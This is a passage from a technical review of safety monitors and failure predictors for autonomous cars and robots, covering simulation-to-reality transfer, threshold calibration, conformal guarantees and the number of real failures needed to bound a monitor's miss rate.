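The reality-gap survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues suggests why the evidence for full-size cars remains limited. Of the 235 studies, 76 used a full-size vehicle, but few studies trace a difference between simulation and reality from the sensors through the car's behaviour to the pass or fail verdict. The survey sorts measurements into four main groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used measurements from at least two groups, and only three used all four.

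Perception has received the most attention, with 84 studies focusing on it alone, compared with 21 for actuation. The small-car experiment and *Cam2Sim* support that priority for networks that steer from camera images, but the J-turns show that it wouldn't suit a monitor that relies on forces or roll. The survey also found 29 studies of complete modular systems but only eight of end-to-end systems, the type that failed most often on simulated images.

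Some researchers compare graded measurements instead of failures. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests of an end-to-end policy, replayed the first two seconds of each and simulated the next eight. Measurements such as the distance to the lane centre correlated strongly with those from the real car. Each simulation starts from a real situation and runs only briefly, so the simulated car has little time to drift from the real one. The same approach might suit a failure predictor, which needs to look only a few seconds ahead.

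The survey's ten categories of tested system don't include failure predictors. Other researchers can't easily study them with existing data, because 188 of the 235 studies released neither code nor data. *Cam2Sim* did release files, including the driving network, a recording from the real car and the tools to recreate the simulated drives. Researchers could use them to compare a failure predictor's scores on real, photograph-based and ordinary simulated images of one street. Since the real car never failed there, the comparison could reveal false alarms but not missed failures.

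## Do monitors trained in simulation work on real machines?

Researchers trained a monitor in simulation, then reset its alarm thresholds with three minutes of real motion. The monitor detected most of the faults they created on a real humanoid robot. There is very little direct evidence about cars. The closest driving studies trained their monitors on a physical car, so they show how well a monitor works in new conditions but not whether one trained in simulation works on the road.

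### Safety monitors on small cars

An early design drove more cautiously when its camera images were unfamiliar. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, gave a small robot car a neural network for fast driving and an autoencoder that checked whether the camera images resembled the training data. The robot moved 50 percent faster in familiar kinds of places than with a cautious baseline policy, and returned to cautious behaviour in unfamiliar ones so that it could collect new training data safely. According to Richter's thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), the system can start with no training, label its own data and gradually add to its set of familiar environments.

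This approach avoids the transfer problem, because the robot can learn in the place where it works. False alarms also do little harm, since they only slow the robot down. But on a public road, a car that slowed down at every unfamiliar sight could be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

A later predictor, from *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), uses recent camera images to estimate the probability that a car will still be on the track after a set number of frames. One version does this in a single step. Another first forecasts the coming images in compressed form, then classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe.

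To check the probabilities, the researchers sort the predictions into groups of equal size and compare each group's average prediction with the share of cases that were actually safe. They repeat this on many random samples to get an error margin for each group. With a margin of 0.05, a prediction of 0.90 becomes a range from 0.85 to 0.95. Each group's margin stays the same after calibration, so the range widens only if the prediction moves into a group with a larger margin. A confident but wrong prediction would therefore keep its narrow range, although the researchers argue that the range will widen in unfamiliar situations.

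Forecasting also creates a distribution shift, because forecast images contain distortions that camera images lack. The predictor adapts by making several altered copies of each image and adjusting itself so that its average answer across them becomes more confident. This method needs no labels, and the paper reports high accuracy and far fewer false positives with it, but a more confident answer can still be wrong. The experiments test a simulated racing car and a physical Donkey Car separately, so they don't show whether a predictor trained on one works on the other.

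### A warning that weakens in the dark

In a follow-up, *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on normal drives by a physical Donkey Car around a 20-metre indoor track. A moment counted as unsafe if the car was more than a set distance from the centre of its path. They then tested the predictor in conditions it had not learned from: darkness, blurred images, random errors in the steering and throttle commands, and processing delays that froze the camera image.

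The predictor's average ROC-AUC fell from 0.944 in normal conditions to 0.676 in darkness, even though the recordings in darkness contain a larger share of safe moments (63 percent, against 53 percent in normal conditions). These figures measure how well the predictor separates safe moments from unsafe ones within each condition, which few driving studies report. The drop fits the shared-cause argument.

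Performance dropped most for predictions further ahead. In darkness, the ROC-AUC was 0.834 for predictions five frames ahead but 0.547 for 50 frames ahead, which is close to random guessing. The first figure may overstate the predictor's ability, because a car that is already far from the centre will usually still be there five frames later.

The researchers didn't retrain the predictor. They corrected its confidence with a small calibrator that has only 13 adjustable numbers. If p is the predicted chance of staying safe, the corrected chance p′ is

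logit(p′) = logit(p) / T, where T = T₀ · exp(aρ + bδ)

Here logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), ρ measures how unusual the images are, and δ measures how unusual the driving commands and forecasts are. T₀ is the correction for normal conditions, and a and b are weights. In unfamiliar conditions, T grows and pulls the prediction towards 50 percent. For example, a T of 3 turns a prediction of 95 percent into 73 percent.

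The calibrator learned its weights partly from artificial disturbances, such as fog and image compression, that differed in type from those in the tests. This is a small transfer from synthetic to real conditions, although the predictor itself had learned from real drives. The table shows the *calibration error*, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual results. The last column shows the error if the predictor always predicted 50 percent, calculated from the share of safe moments in each test.

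| Condition | ROC-AUC | Error before correction | Error after correction | Error if always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.676 | 0.365 | 0.165 | 0.134 |
| Blur | 0.774 | 0.221 | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Command errors | 0.763 | 0.251 | 0.076 | 0.024 |
| Delays | 0.756 | 0.259 | 0.127 | 0.074 |
| Average | 0.742 | 0.274 | 0.116 | 0.110 |

The correction more than halved the average error and beat the best existing method, which had an error of 0.184. But always predicting 50 percent would do about as well, so the low error is weak evidence that the predictor's warnings are useful. Unlike a constant prediction, the corrected predictor can still rank moments by danger.

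Dividing by T also never moves a prediction across 50 percent, so if that is the alarm threshold, this step can't turn a missed failure into an alarm. With a stricter threshold, such as an alarm whenever the chance of staying safe falls below 80 percent, the lower confidence in unfamiliar conditions would trigger more alarms, both true and false.

### Errors that the simulator hides

A monitor trained in simulation can also miss whatever the simulator leaves out. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies such errors, called *blind spots*, and gives the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A policy trained there may be unable to tell an ambulance from any other large white vehicle, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator can't correct this. *Blind Spot Detection for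 Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) points out that uncertainty scores don't help either, because the policy is confident in its mistake.

A situation in the simulator is a blind spot if the policy's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the policy. One bad result is therefore enough to prove a blind spot, but good results can't rule one out, however many there are. For example, if one in 100 large white vehicles is an ambulance, a policy that has met 100 such vehicles still has a 37 percent chance of never having met an ambulance.

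The researchers train the monitor on feedback from the target setting. An expert either corrects the policy as it acts or demonstrates the task. The method combines the expert's labels for each situation, which sometimes conflict, then trains a classifier to find similar situations. This works only if blind spots have visible signs, such as an ambulance's size and colour.

The 2018 tests used two simple video games, Catcher and FlappyBird, instead of cars. The "real world" was a modified version of each game, with dangers that the policy couldn't detect. In FlappyBird, with an expert who tolerated minor errors, the policy's average reward was −316 without help and 12.7 with constant help. With a monitor trained on the expert's corrections, the reward was −125 and the expert helped only 14 percent of the time.

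When the monitor learned from demonstrations of the expert's own play, with a review of the moments where the policy would have acted differently, the reward fell to −373, worse than never asking. The expert had avoided the dangerous positions, so the data contained no examples of them. Recordings of a careful human driver could leave the same gap in a car's training data.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues later modelled the blind spots of both the human and the policy to decide which should be in control (*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, 2019). In *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, MIT CSAIL described work with autonomous cars and robots as the next step.

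### A humanoid robot's normal motion

RAPT is the clearest case of a monitor that was trained in simulation and then worked on a physical machine. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained it on simulations of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, moving normally. It checks readings from the robot's own body, such as joint positions, 50 times a second and uses no camera.

For each reading x, a network with a memory of earlier readings gives an expected value μ and an expected spread σ. The score is the negative log-likelihood of the reading under a normal distribution:

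ℓ = ½ log(2πσ²) + (x − μ)² / 2σ²

The second term makes the score sensitive to changes in readings that are normally steady. A deviation of 0.1 adds 12.5 to the score if the expected spread is 0.02, but only 0.125 if the spread is 0.2.

RAPT raises an alarm if the score for any single reading exceeds its highest value in normal calibration runs by more than five standard deviations, or if the average score exceeds its own highest value by more than three standard deviations. Checking each reading separately can help catch a fault that affects only one or two joints, which an average over the whole body can hide. An optional check flags readings outside their normal range.

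RAPT's network learned only from simulation, but the researchers set the alarm thresholds for the hardware tests using three one-minute runs on the real robot, so the tests measured a recalibrated monitor. These runs establish how large the network's errors are on a healthy robot, which keeps ordinary differences between simulation and reality from triggering the alarm. With thresholds set in simulation, those differences can trigger it, which the researchers consider a useful way to find them. During setup, RAPT also revealed badly tuned wrist motors.

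The hardware tests consisted of 63 runs with deliberate faults and 15 normal ones. The faults included pushes, collisions, extra loads, motor failures and noisy sensors. The table compares RAPT with three older anomaly detectors trained on the same simulated data.

| Monitor | Faults detected, of 63 | False alarms, of 15 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 1 |
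| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation Forest | 16 | 2 |

The full monitor detected 89 percent of the faults. The older detectors did far worse with the same training data, so simulated data alone doesn't explain the success. In simulation, with false alarms limited to 0.5 percent of runs, RAPT also did better, detecting 67 to 75 percent of faults, depending on the task, while the best older detector found 30 to 44 percent.

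Fifteen normal runs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. One false alarm in 15 runs is 6.7 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from less than 1 percent to about 32 percent. Each normal run lasted one to ten minutes, so the false alarm came in less than two and a half hours of normal operation. To confirm a rate below 0.5 percent on the real robot, researchers would need about 600 normal runs without a false alarm. The thresholds do seem to keep working for at least a day, because the researchers recorded half of the longer runs the day after calibration.

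RAPT's task is also easier than predicting failures, because an alarm counts as correct if the researchers had created a fault, whether or not the robot was about to fall. A safety stop ended many of the faulty runs early. On a subset of 27 runs long enough for another detector to analyse, RAPT with the range check found 75 percent of the faults, so it may be less reliable for subtle faults, which let the robot keep moving for longer.

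### A failure probe for robot arms

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried a similar transfer with a monitor that uses the internal features of π0, a policy that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. As in SRP, a probe turns the policy's features into a risk score at every moment. The researchers trained the probe on simulated runs, then set its threshold using runs on a real arm. The real runs included deliberate changes, such as extra objects on the table or a reworded instruction.

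The threshold varies over a run. At each moment, it equals the average score of successful runs plus a margin that depends on a tolerance α. A larger α lowers the threshold and produces more alarms.

The paper reports that the probe trained in simulation beat one trained on real runs, with an F1 score of 0.523 against 0.478 and a ROC-AUC of 0.410 against 0.228. A ROC-AUC below 0.5 doesn't mean here, as it normally would, that a monitor ranks successes as more dangerous than failures, because the researchers measure the area only under the part of the curve that their chosen tolerances cover. If the false positive rate never exceeds 60 percent, a perfect monitor scores 0.60 and guessing scores 0.18. A monitor that always predicts failure scores 0. The published figures also appear to average the area as it builds up from one tolerance to the next, which would lower them further. We therefore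 can't tell how much of the rise from 0.228 to 0.410 comes from better ranking and how much from a wider range of false positive rates.

The F1 scores are easier to interpret but not impressive. Always predicting failure would score 0.732 on the real arm, because about 58 percent of the test runs failed. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, whose score is an average over many tolerances, including strict ones that allow few alarms. A monitor that raised alarms at random on a share α of the runs would average about 0.41 over the 15 published tolerances. The transferred probe beats this, so it probably learned something in simulation that also applies to the real arm.

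The transferred probe did not beat the best probe trained on real data. The figure of 0.478 matches the average for the version that used the altered runs for both training and calibration. A version that used them only for training averages 0.550, higher than the transferred probe's 0.523, but the transferred probe came close without learning from any real run. It had more runs to learn from (about 540, compared with 76 real ones) but fewer failures (31, compared with 53).

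### Which inputs carry over best?

Monitors that use body readings, such as joint angles, have the strongest evidence of working on real machines after training in simulation, although RAPT and SAFECAST differ in too many ways to compare directly. Unlike a camera image, a joint angle means the same thing in a simulator and on a real robot. A short calibration run can correct steady differences, such as a constant sensor error.

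For cars, however, body readings are less useful for detecting danger. A humanoid usually fails by losing its balance, which directly affects its joints, but a car can move smoothly until it hits a pedestrian that its policy failed to detect. Its speed, turning rate and steering response could indicate a skid or a mechanical fault, but many other failures begin outside the car. Some readings also transfer badly, as sideways acceleration and roll did in the J-turn tests, and resetting a threshold can't correct a relationship that the simulator models incorrectly.

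Images were the more informative input on the Donkey Car. Mao and colleagues tested how well two scores could distinguish the four abnormal conditions from normal driving. Image reconstruction error had an average ROC-AUC of 0.830, compared with 0.588 for the score based on steering commands and forecasts. Image reconstruction error was better even when the commands were faulty, at 0.813 against 0.669. The researchers explain that faulty commands soon take the car to unusual positions, where the camera records unusual views. Combining the two scores raised the ROC-AUC for this fault slightly, to 0.843.

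The weaker score didn't include measurements of the car's actual motion, so this result doesn't show that images are better than body readings in general. An unusual position alone may not explain the higher reconstruction error, because the car was already far from the centre of its path in almost half of the normal recordings. A change in the room's lighting between recording sessions could also have raised the error.

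All of these images came from the real car. If an autoencoder had been trained on simulated images instead, a higher threshold could stop constant alarms on real ones. But the monitor would be useful only if danger still raised the error clearly above its normal level on real images. The small-car experiments suggest that this would be difficult, because differences in sensor data caused most of the reality gap in those experiments.

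A policy's internal features lie somewhere between images and body readings. SRP's results within CARLA show that a probe can work on new routes when the simulator and the policy stay the same. In SAFECAST, where transfer was weaker, the images changed and the policy probably did too, since the researchers had fine-tuned π0 on 20 real demonstrations before using it on the arm. For a car, features that describe its own motion and planned path may transfer better than those that describe the scene, because a sharp swerve means much the same in simulation and on a real road. SRP relied mainly on these motion and path features. But they still come from a network that processes camera images, so a change in the images could distort them too.

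## What does it take to adapt a predictor to a new setting?

Engineers can correct a predictor's false alarm rate in a new setting with a fairly small amount of data from safe driving there. Measuring its miss rate is much harder, because this requires failures from the new setting, and a good driving policy produces few. Even if a predictor catches all of n failures, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is one in ten for 30 failures.

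### Resetting the threshold on safe driving

The simplest remedy is to record the predictor's scores during safe driving in the new setting and move the alarm threshold until the false alarm rate is acceptable. Conformal calibration needs at least 19 safe drives to limit false alarms to 5 percent of drives, and with exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score among them. RAPT, a monitor for humanoid robots, needed only three minutes of normal motion, but its thresholds came with no guarantee.

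In SRP's transfer tests, Liang and colleagues also reset the thresholds to allow at most 5 percent false positives. In three of the six transfers, the old threshold had produced fewer false positives than the limit allowed, and the new one raised event recall by 5 to 12 percentage points. In the other three, the old threshold had exceeded the limit, and the new one lowered recall by 1 to 6 points. Resetting a threshold trades false alarms against missed failures but doesn't change how the predictor ranks moments.

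The researchers had access to labelled failures when they chose the new thresholds, but they could have found the same thresholds from safe driving alone. They wanted to flag as many dangerous frames as possible within the false positive limit. Lowering a threshold never reduces the number of flagged frames, so the best choice is always the lowest threshold that keeps false positives on safe frames within the limit.

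However, an engineer who has only safe drives can't measure recall at that threshold. On the small set of Leaderboard routes, the new thresholds kept false positives within the limit for every policy, but SRP caught 76.5 percent of VAD's failures and only 44.4 percent of UniAD's.

A reset threshold also applies only to the conditions of the recorded drives. A threshold raised for fog is too high once the fog lifts, so a car that drives in both fog and clear weather needs two thresholds and a reliable way to tell which one applies.

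### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Engineers can do without target data if they are willing to assume a limit on how much the setting has changed. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, built a monitor on this idea. STL, or signal temporal logic, is a notation for requirements with time limits, such as staying above a certain height for the next 105 time steps. The method has four steps:

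1. A network predicts the rest of the drive, and the monitor calculates the predicted safety margin, for instance the smallest distance to the lane edge. A negative margin means a failure.
2. On K recorded source drives, the engineer subtracts the true margin from the predicted one and sorts these errors from low to high.
3. One of the errors becomes the allowance C.
4. During a new drive, the monitor subtracts C from the predicted margin and treats the drive as safe only if the result is above zero.

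The method assumes that the total variation distance between source and target drives is at most ε. For this distance and a tolerated error rate δ, the general formula of Zhao and colleagues simplifies to

position = (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up

When ε is 0, this is ordinary conformal calibration. When ε is between 0 and δ, the engineer aims for an error rate of δ − ε in the source setting, which leaves ε for the shift. If ε is as large as δ, no finite allowance is enough, so the alarm always sounds.

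The drawback is a wider safety margin and therefore more alarms. Zhao and colleagues don't measure the extra alarms, but an invented example can illustrate them. Suppose the prediction errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the predicted margins on safe drives are normally distributed with a mean of 40 centimetres and a standard deviation of 12. The table uses a tolerated error rate of 5 percent and assumes a large calibration set, except in the second column.

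| Assumed shift ε | Fewest calibration drives | Allowance C | Safe drives with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 16 cm | 2.5% |
| 0.03 | 49 | 21 cm | 5% |
| 0.04 | 99 | 23 cm | 8% |
| 0.049 | 999 | 31 cm | 22% |
| 0.05 | no number is enough | unlimited | 100% |

These are small shifts. In one test, Zhao and colleagues simulated a robot arm that moves a box, and shifted the range of starting positions by one centimetre along two axes. They estimated the resulting shift in the prediction errors at 0.051 for their main method. The method still worked because they tolerated an error rate of 20 percent. If they had tolerated only 5 percent, the one-centimetre change would have been too large. The test left out runs in which the arm failed to grasp the box.

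Zhao and colleagues estimated ε from 800 runs in each setting, but only to validate the method. They suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter in practice. An engineer with 800 target runs could calibrate on them directly and wouldn't need the assumption. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to drone swarms in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, and likewise note that the size of the shift is often unknown beforehand.

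Even with a correct ε, the guarantee applies to drives as a whole, not to failures in particular. At most 5 percent of drives will be worse than the monitor's lower limit. If 1 percent of drives end in failure, a monitor that missed every failure could still meet this guarantee.

### Translating between simulated and real images

Image translation can make simulated and real images look more alike. Engineers can use a network such as CycleGAN to make simulated drives look real, then train a predictor on them. They can also make a real car's camera images look simulated before passing them to a predictor trained in simulation. Both methods need ordinary camera images from the target setting, but no examples of failures there. Some translation networks, such as pix2pix, also need simulated and real images of the same scenes.

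An engineer still has to judge whether the redrawn images are good enough. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing* (2024), Lambertenghi and Stocco tested whether standard image-quality metrics can help. They translated images with pix2pix and CycleGAN, gave them to networks for vehicle detection and lane keeping, and compared each metric with the networks' prediction errors, confidence and attention maps.

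According to Stocco's later summary, the metrics agreed poorly with the behaviour. Metrics that score single images correlated weakly or negligibly with it, and several had correlations of the wrong sign, so images with better scores could go with worse behaviour. The two best had correlations of at most 0.30.

Metrics that compare whole sets of images did better. The Fréchet Inception Distance worked best for lane keeping, and the Kernel Inception Distance worked best for vehicle detection. But these metrics give one number for a whole set, so they can't identify the individual frames that would mislead a failure predictor.

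The researchers then designed metrics that consider only the parts of an image that matter for the task, such as the lane or other vehicles. These metrics agreed better with the networks' behaviour, but their highest correlation with prediction error was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in that error.

The study tested driving networks on recorded images but did not test failure predictors. Translation carries an extra risk for predictors because translation networks sometimes omit objects or blend them together. If one omits a pedestrian, the predictor receives an image of an empty road. A network trained on clear-weather images might also redraw fog as clear air, which would lower the reconstruction error just when it should rise. Translation also can't correct differences in how the simulated and real cars move.

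### Checking whether the model still fits

A car can also check during the drive whether the model behind its monitor still predicts what happens. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, developed a general method for this. Before each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state. After the step, the monitor scores the prediction, for example with the *Brier score*:

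score = Σ (p(x) − o(x))²

Here p(x) is the predicted probability of state x, and o(x) is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for all others. The monitor averages the scores and calculates an interval around the average. With high probability, the interval contains the true expected score at every moment of the run.

Suppose a model gives a 90 percent chance that a car will still be in its lane one second later. The prediction scores 0.02 if the car stays in its lane and 1.62 if it doesn't. The average score will be about 0.18 if the model is right and about 0.50 if the real chance is only 70 percent. In the second case, by the formula of Henzinger and colleagues, it takes roughly 200 observations for a 95 percent interval around the average to exclude 0.18.

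This check needs only a score with fixed limits and a prediction made before the outcome. Unlike conformal calibration, it doesn't require exchangeable data. It also needs no labelled failures, because it compares the prediction with the next state.

Henzinger and colleagues tested a version that compares two models. They used eight *Markov chains*, which are simple systems that move between states with fixed probabilities. They altered a model's probabilities and counted how many observations the monitor needed to detect that the true ones predicted better. When they inverted the probabilities, it needed an average of 29 to 52 observations. When they added mild random noise, it needed 71 to 105 in five of the chains, but in the other three it still had no result after 1,000.

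The check can only warn that the failure predictor may no longer be reliable, not repair it. The car can then slow down or hand over control. The check also requires states that the monitor can fully observe, such as the car's position and speed, but many dangers come from traffic that the car perceives only partly.

A model can also have a good average score while making rare but serious errors. If it is completely wrong about one step in 1,000, the worst possible score of 2 on that step raises the average by only 0.002. Henzinger and colleagues offer a weighted version that gives more importance to chosen steps, but its interval narrows more slowly, and someone has to know in advance which steps matter.

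### Learning from failures in the new setting

With labelled failures from the new setting, engineers can try to repair the ranking itself. Liang and colleagues provide some evidence that labelled failures help, though only within the source setting. Their temporal consistency score applies a fixed rule to changes in plans and controls. When they instead trained a simple classifier on the same changes, *average precision* (roughly, the precision averaged over all levels of recall) rose from 0.127 to 0.231 on DriveTransformer, and it also rose on the other two policies.

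Training on labels can't supply information that a monitor's signals lack. Another monitor in the same study compares the planning costs of possible traffic movements. On DriveTransformer, it had ranked frames no better than chance, and training a classifier on its signals lowered average precision from 0.080 to 0.057.

A few dozen failures are too few to retrain a large predictor. SRP has up to 2,300 parameters, but an engineer could keep most of them and relearn only the three weights and one constant that combine its separate scores for other road users, the car itself and the map. Liang and colleagues didn't try this, though each of SRP's extra outputs uses the same number of parameters to predict one kind of failure.

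The framework in *Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems* avoids the shortage of failures by retraining on false alarms, but false alarms provide no new examples of danger. Engineers who retrain on failures also need a separate set of failures for testing, because testing on the same ones would not show whether the predictor can detect new failures.

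### How many failures it takes

If a predictor's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of m for which this chance falls to 5 percent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. The table lists how many failures an engineer needs in order to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below a given level.

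| Miss rate below | No failure missed | One missed | Two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A good predictor can easily fail such a test. One that misses 5 percent of failures has only a 21 percent chance of catching 30 in a row. Current predictors miss more than that. With fixed thresholds, SRP missed 28 to 50 percent of failures on new routes. Even measuring a recall of 70 percent to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 failures.

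*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) offers a weaker guarantee that needs less data. Its method calibrates the threshold on dangerous situations instead of safe ones. With 19 recorded dangers, for example, the threshold can be the lowest of their 19 scores. If the next danger is exchangeable with them, the predictor has a 5 percent chance of missing it.

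This 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 19 dangers that the engineer might have recorded. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses more, and there is a 5 percent chance that the true miss rate exceeds about 15 percent. Luo and colleagues add that misses may come in clusters. This may not matter to a driver who rarely meets danger, but it should matter to a company with a large fleet. The recorded dangers also have to resemble those in the new setting, so the method still requires some failures from that setting, though fewer.

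The main difficulty in adapting a predictor is collecting enough failures. Every hour of ordinary driving adds safe data, but failures are rare, and engineers try to make them rarer. A policy that fails once in 10,000 kilometres has to drive about 300,000 kilometres to produce 30 failures. Testing rain, snow, fog and darkness separately in five cities, with 30 failures for each combination, would take 600 failures and about six million kilometres. Halving the policy's failure rate would double the distance.

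The failures also have to be independent. Thirty cars stuck at the same flooded junction provide little more evidence than one. Updating the policy can make the old failures irrelevant, as retraining did for the Volkswagen's steering network.

Published tests with full-size cars fall far short of these numbers. Fremont and colleagues, for example, recorded only six unsafe runs with their real car. Even if a predictor had warned of all six, that would have shown only that its miss rate was below 39 percent.

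### What simulated and staged failures can replace

Failures are easy enough to produce in simulation that they can be used to train a predictor, compare designs and find situations worth testing on a real car. Stocco describes two ways to generate more of them. *Misbehaviour Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2026) starts with a simulated drive that had no failure, finds the moments where the car came close to failing, and reruns altered versions of those moments. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2025) uses image-generating networks to change the season, weather or place in simulated images, which exposed failures in areas where the driving policy had seemed free of errors.

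But simulated failures can't simply count towards the 30. Suppose a predictor catches all of 300 simulated failures. Its miss rate on simulated failures is then very probably below 1 percent. Its miss rate on real failures could be higher by up to the total variation distance between the distributions of its scores on simulated and real failures. To show that the real miss rate is below 10 percent, an engineer would have to show that this distance is below 0.09, and measuring it takes real failures. Simulating more failures would reduce the sampling error, but it wouldn't show how closely the simulator matches real driving.

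Staging failures on a real machine removes part of that second uncertainty. Engineers can add a virtual obstacle in mixed reality, disturb the camera images or disable a motor, while the car's motion and most of its sensor data remain real. RAPT, for example, detected 56 of 63 staged faults, so its miss rate on faults of those kinds is below about 20 percent with 95 percent confidence.

This figure depends on the mix of faults, which the researchers chose. On DriveTransformer, for example, SRP's extra outputs caught 55 percent of collisions with moving road users and 86 percent of broken traffic rules and departures from the route. Overall recall would be 70 percent in a staged test with equal numbers of these two groups of failures, but 58 percent in real driving if nine in ten failures were collisions with moving road users.

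Engineers can correct for a wrong mix of failures if they know how common each kind is in the new setting. Incident reports and disengagement records can help them estimate this, even if no predictor was running at the time. But they can't make this correction for a kind of failure that nobody thought to stage, such as one involving an ambulance when the simulator had none.
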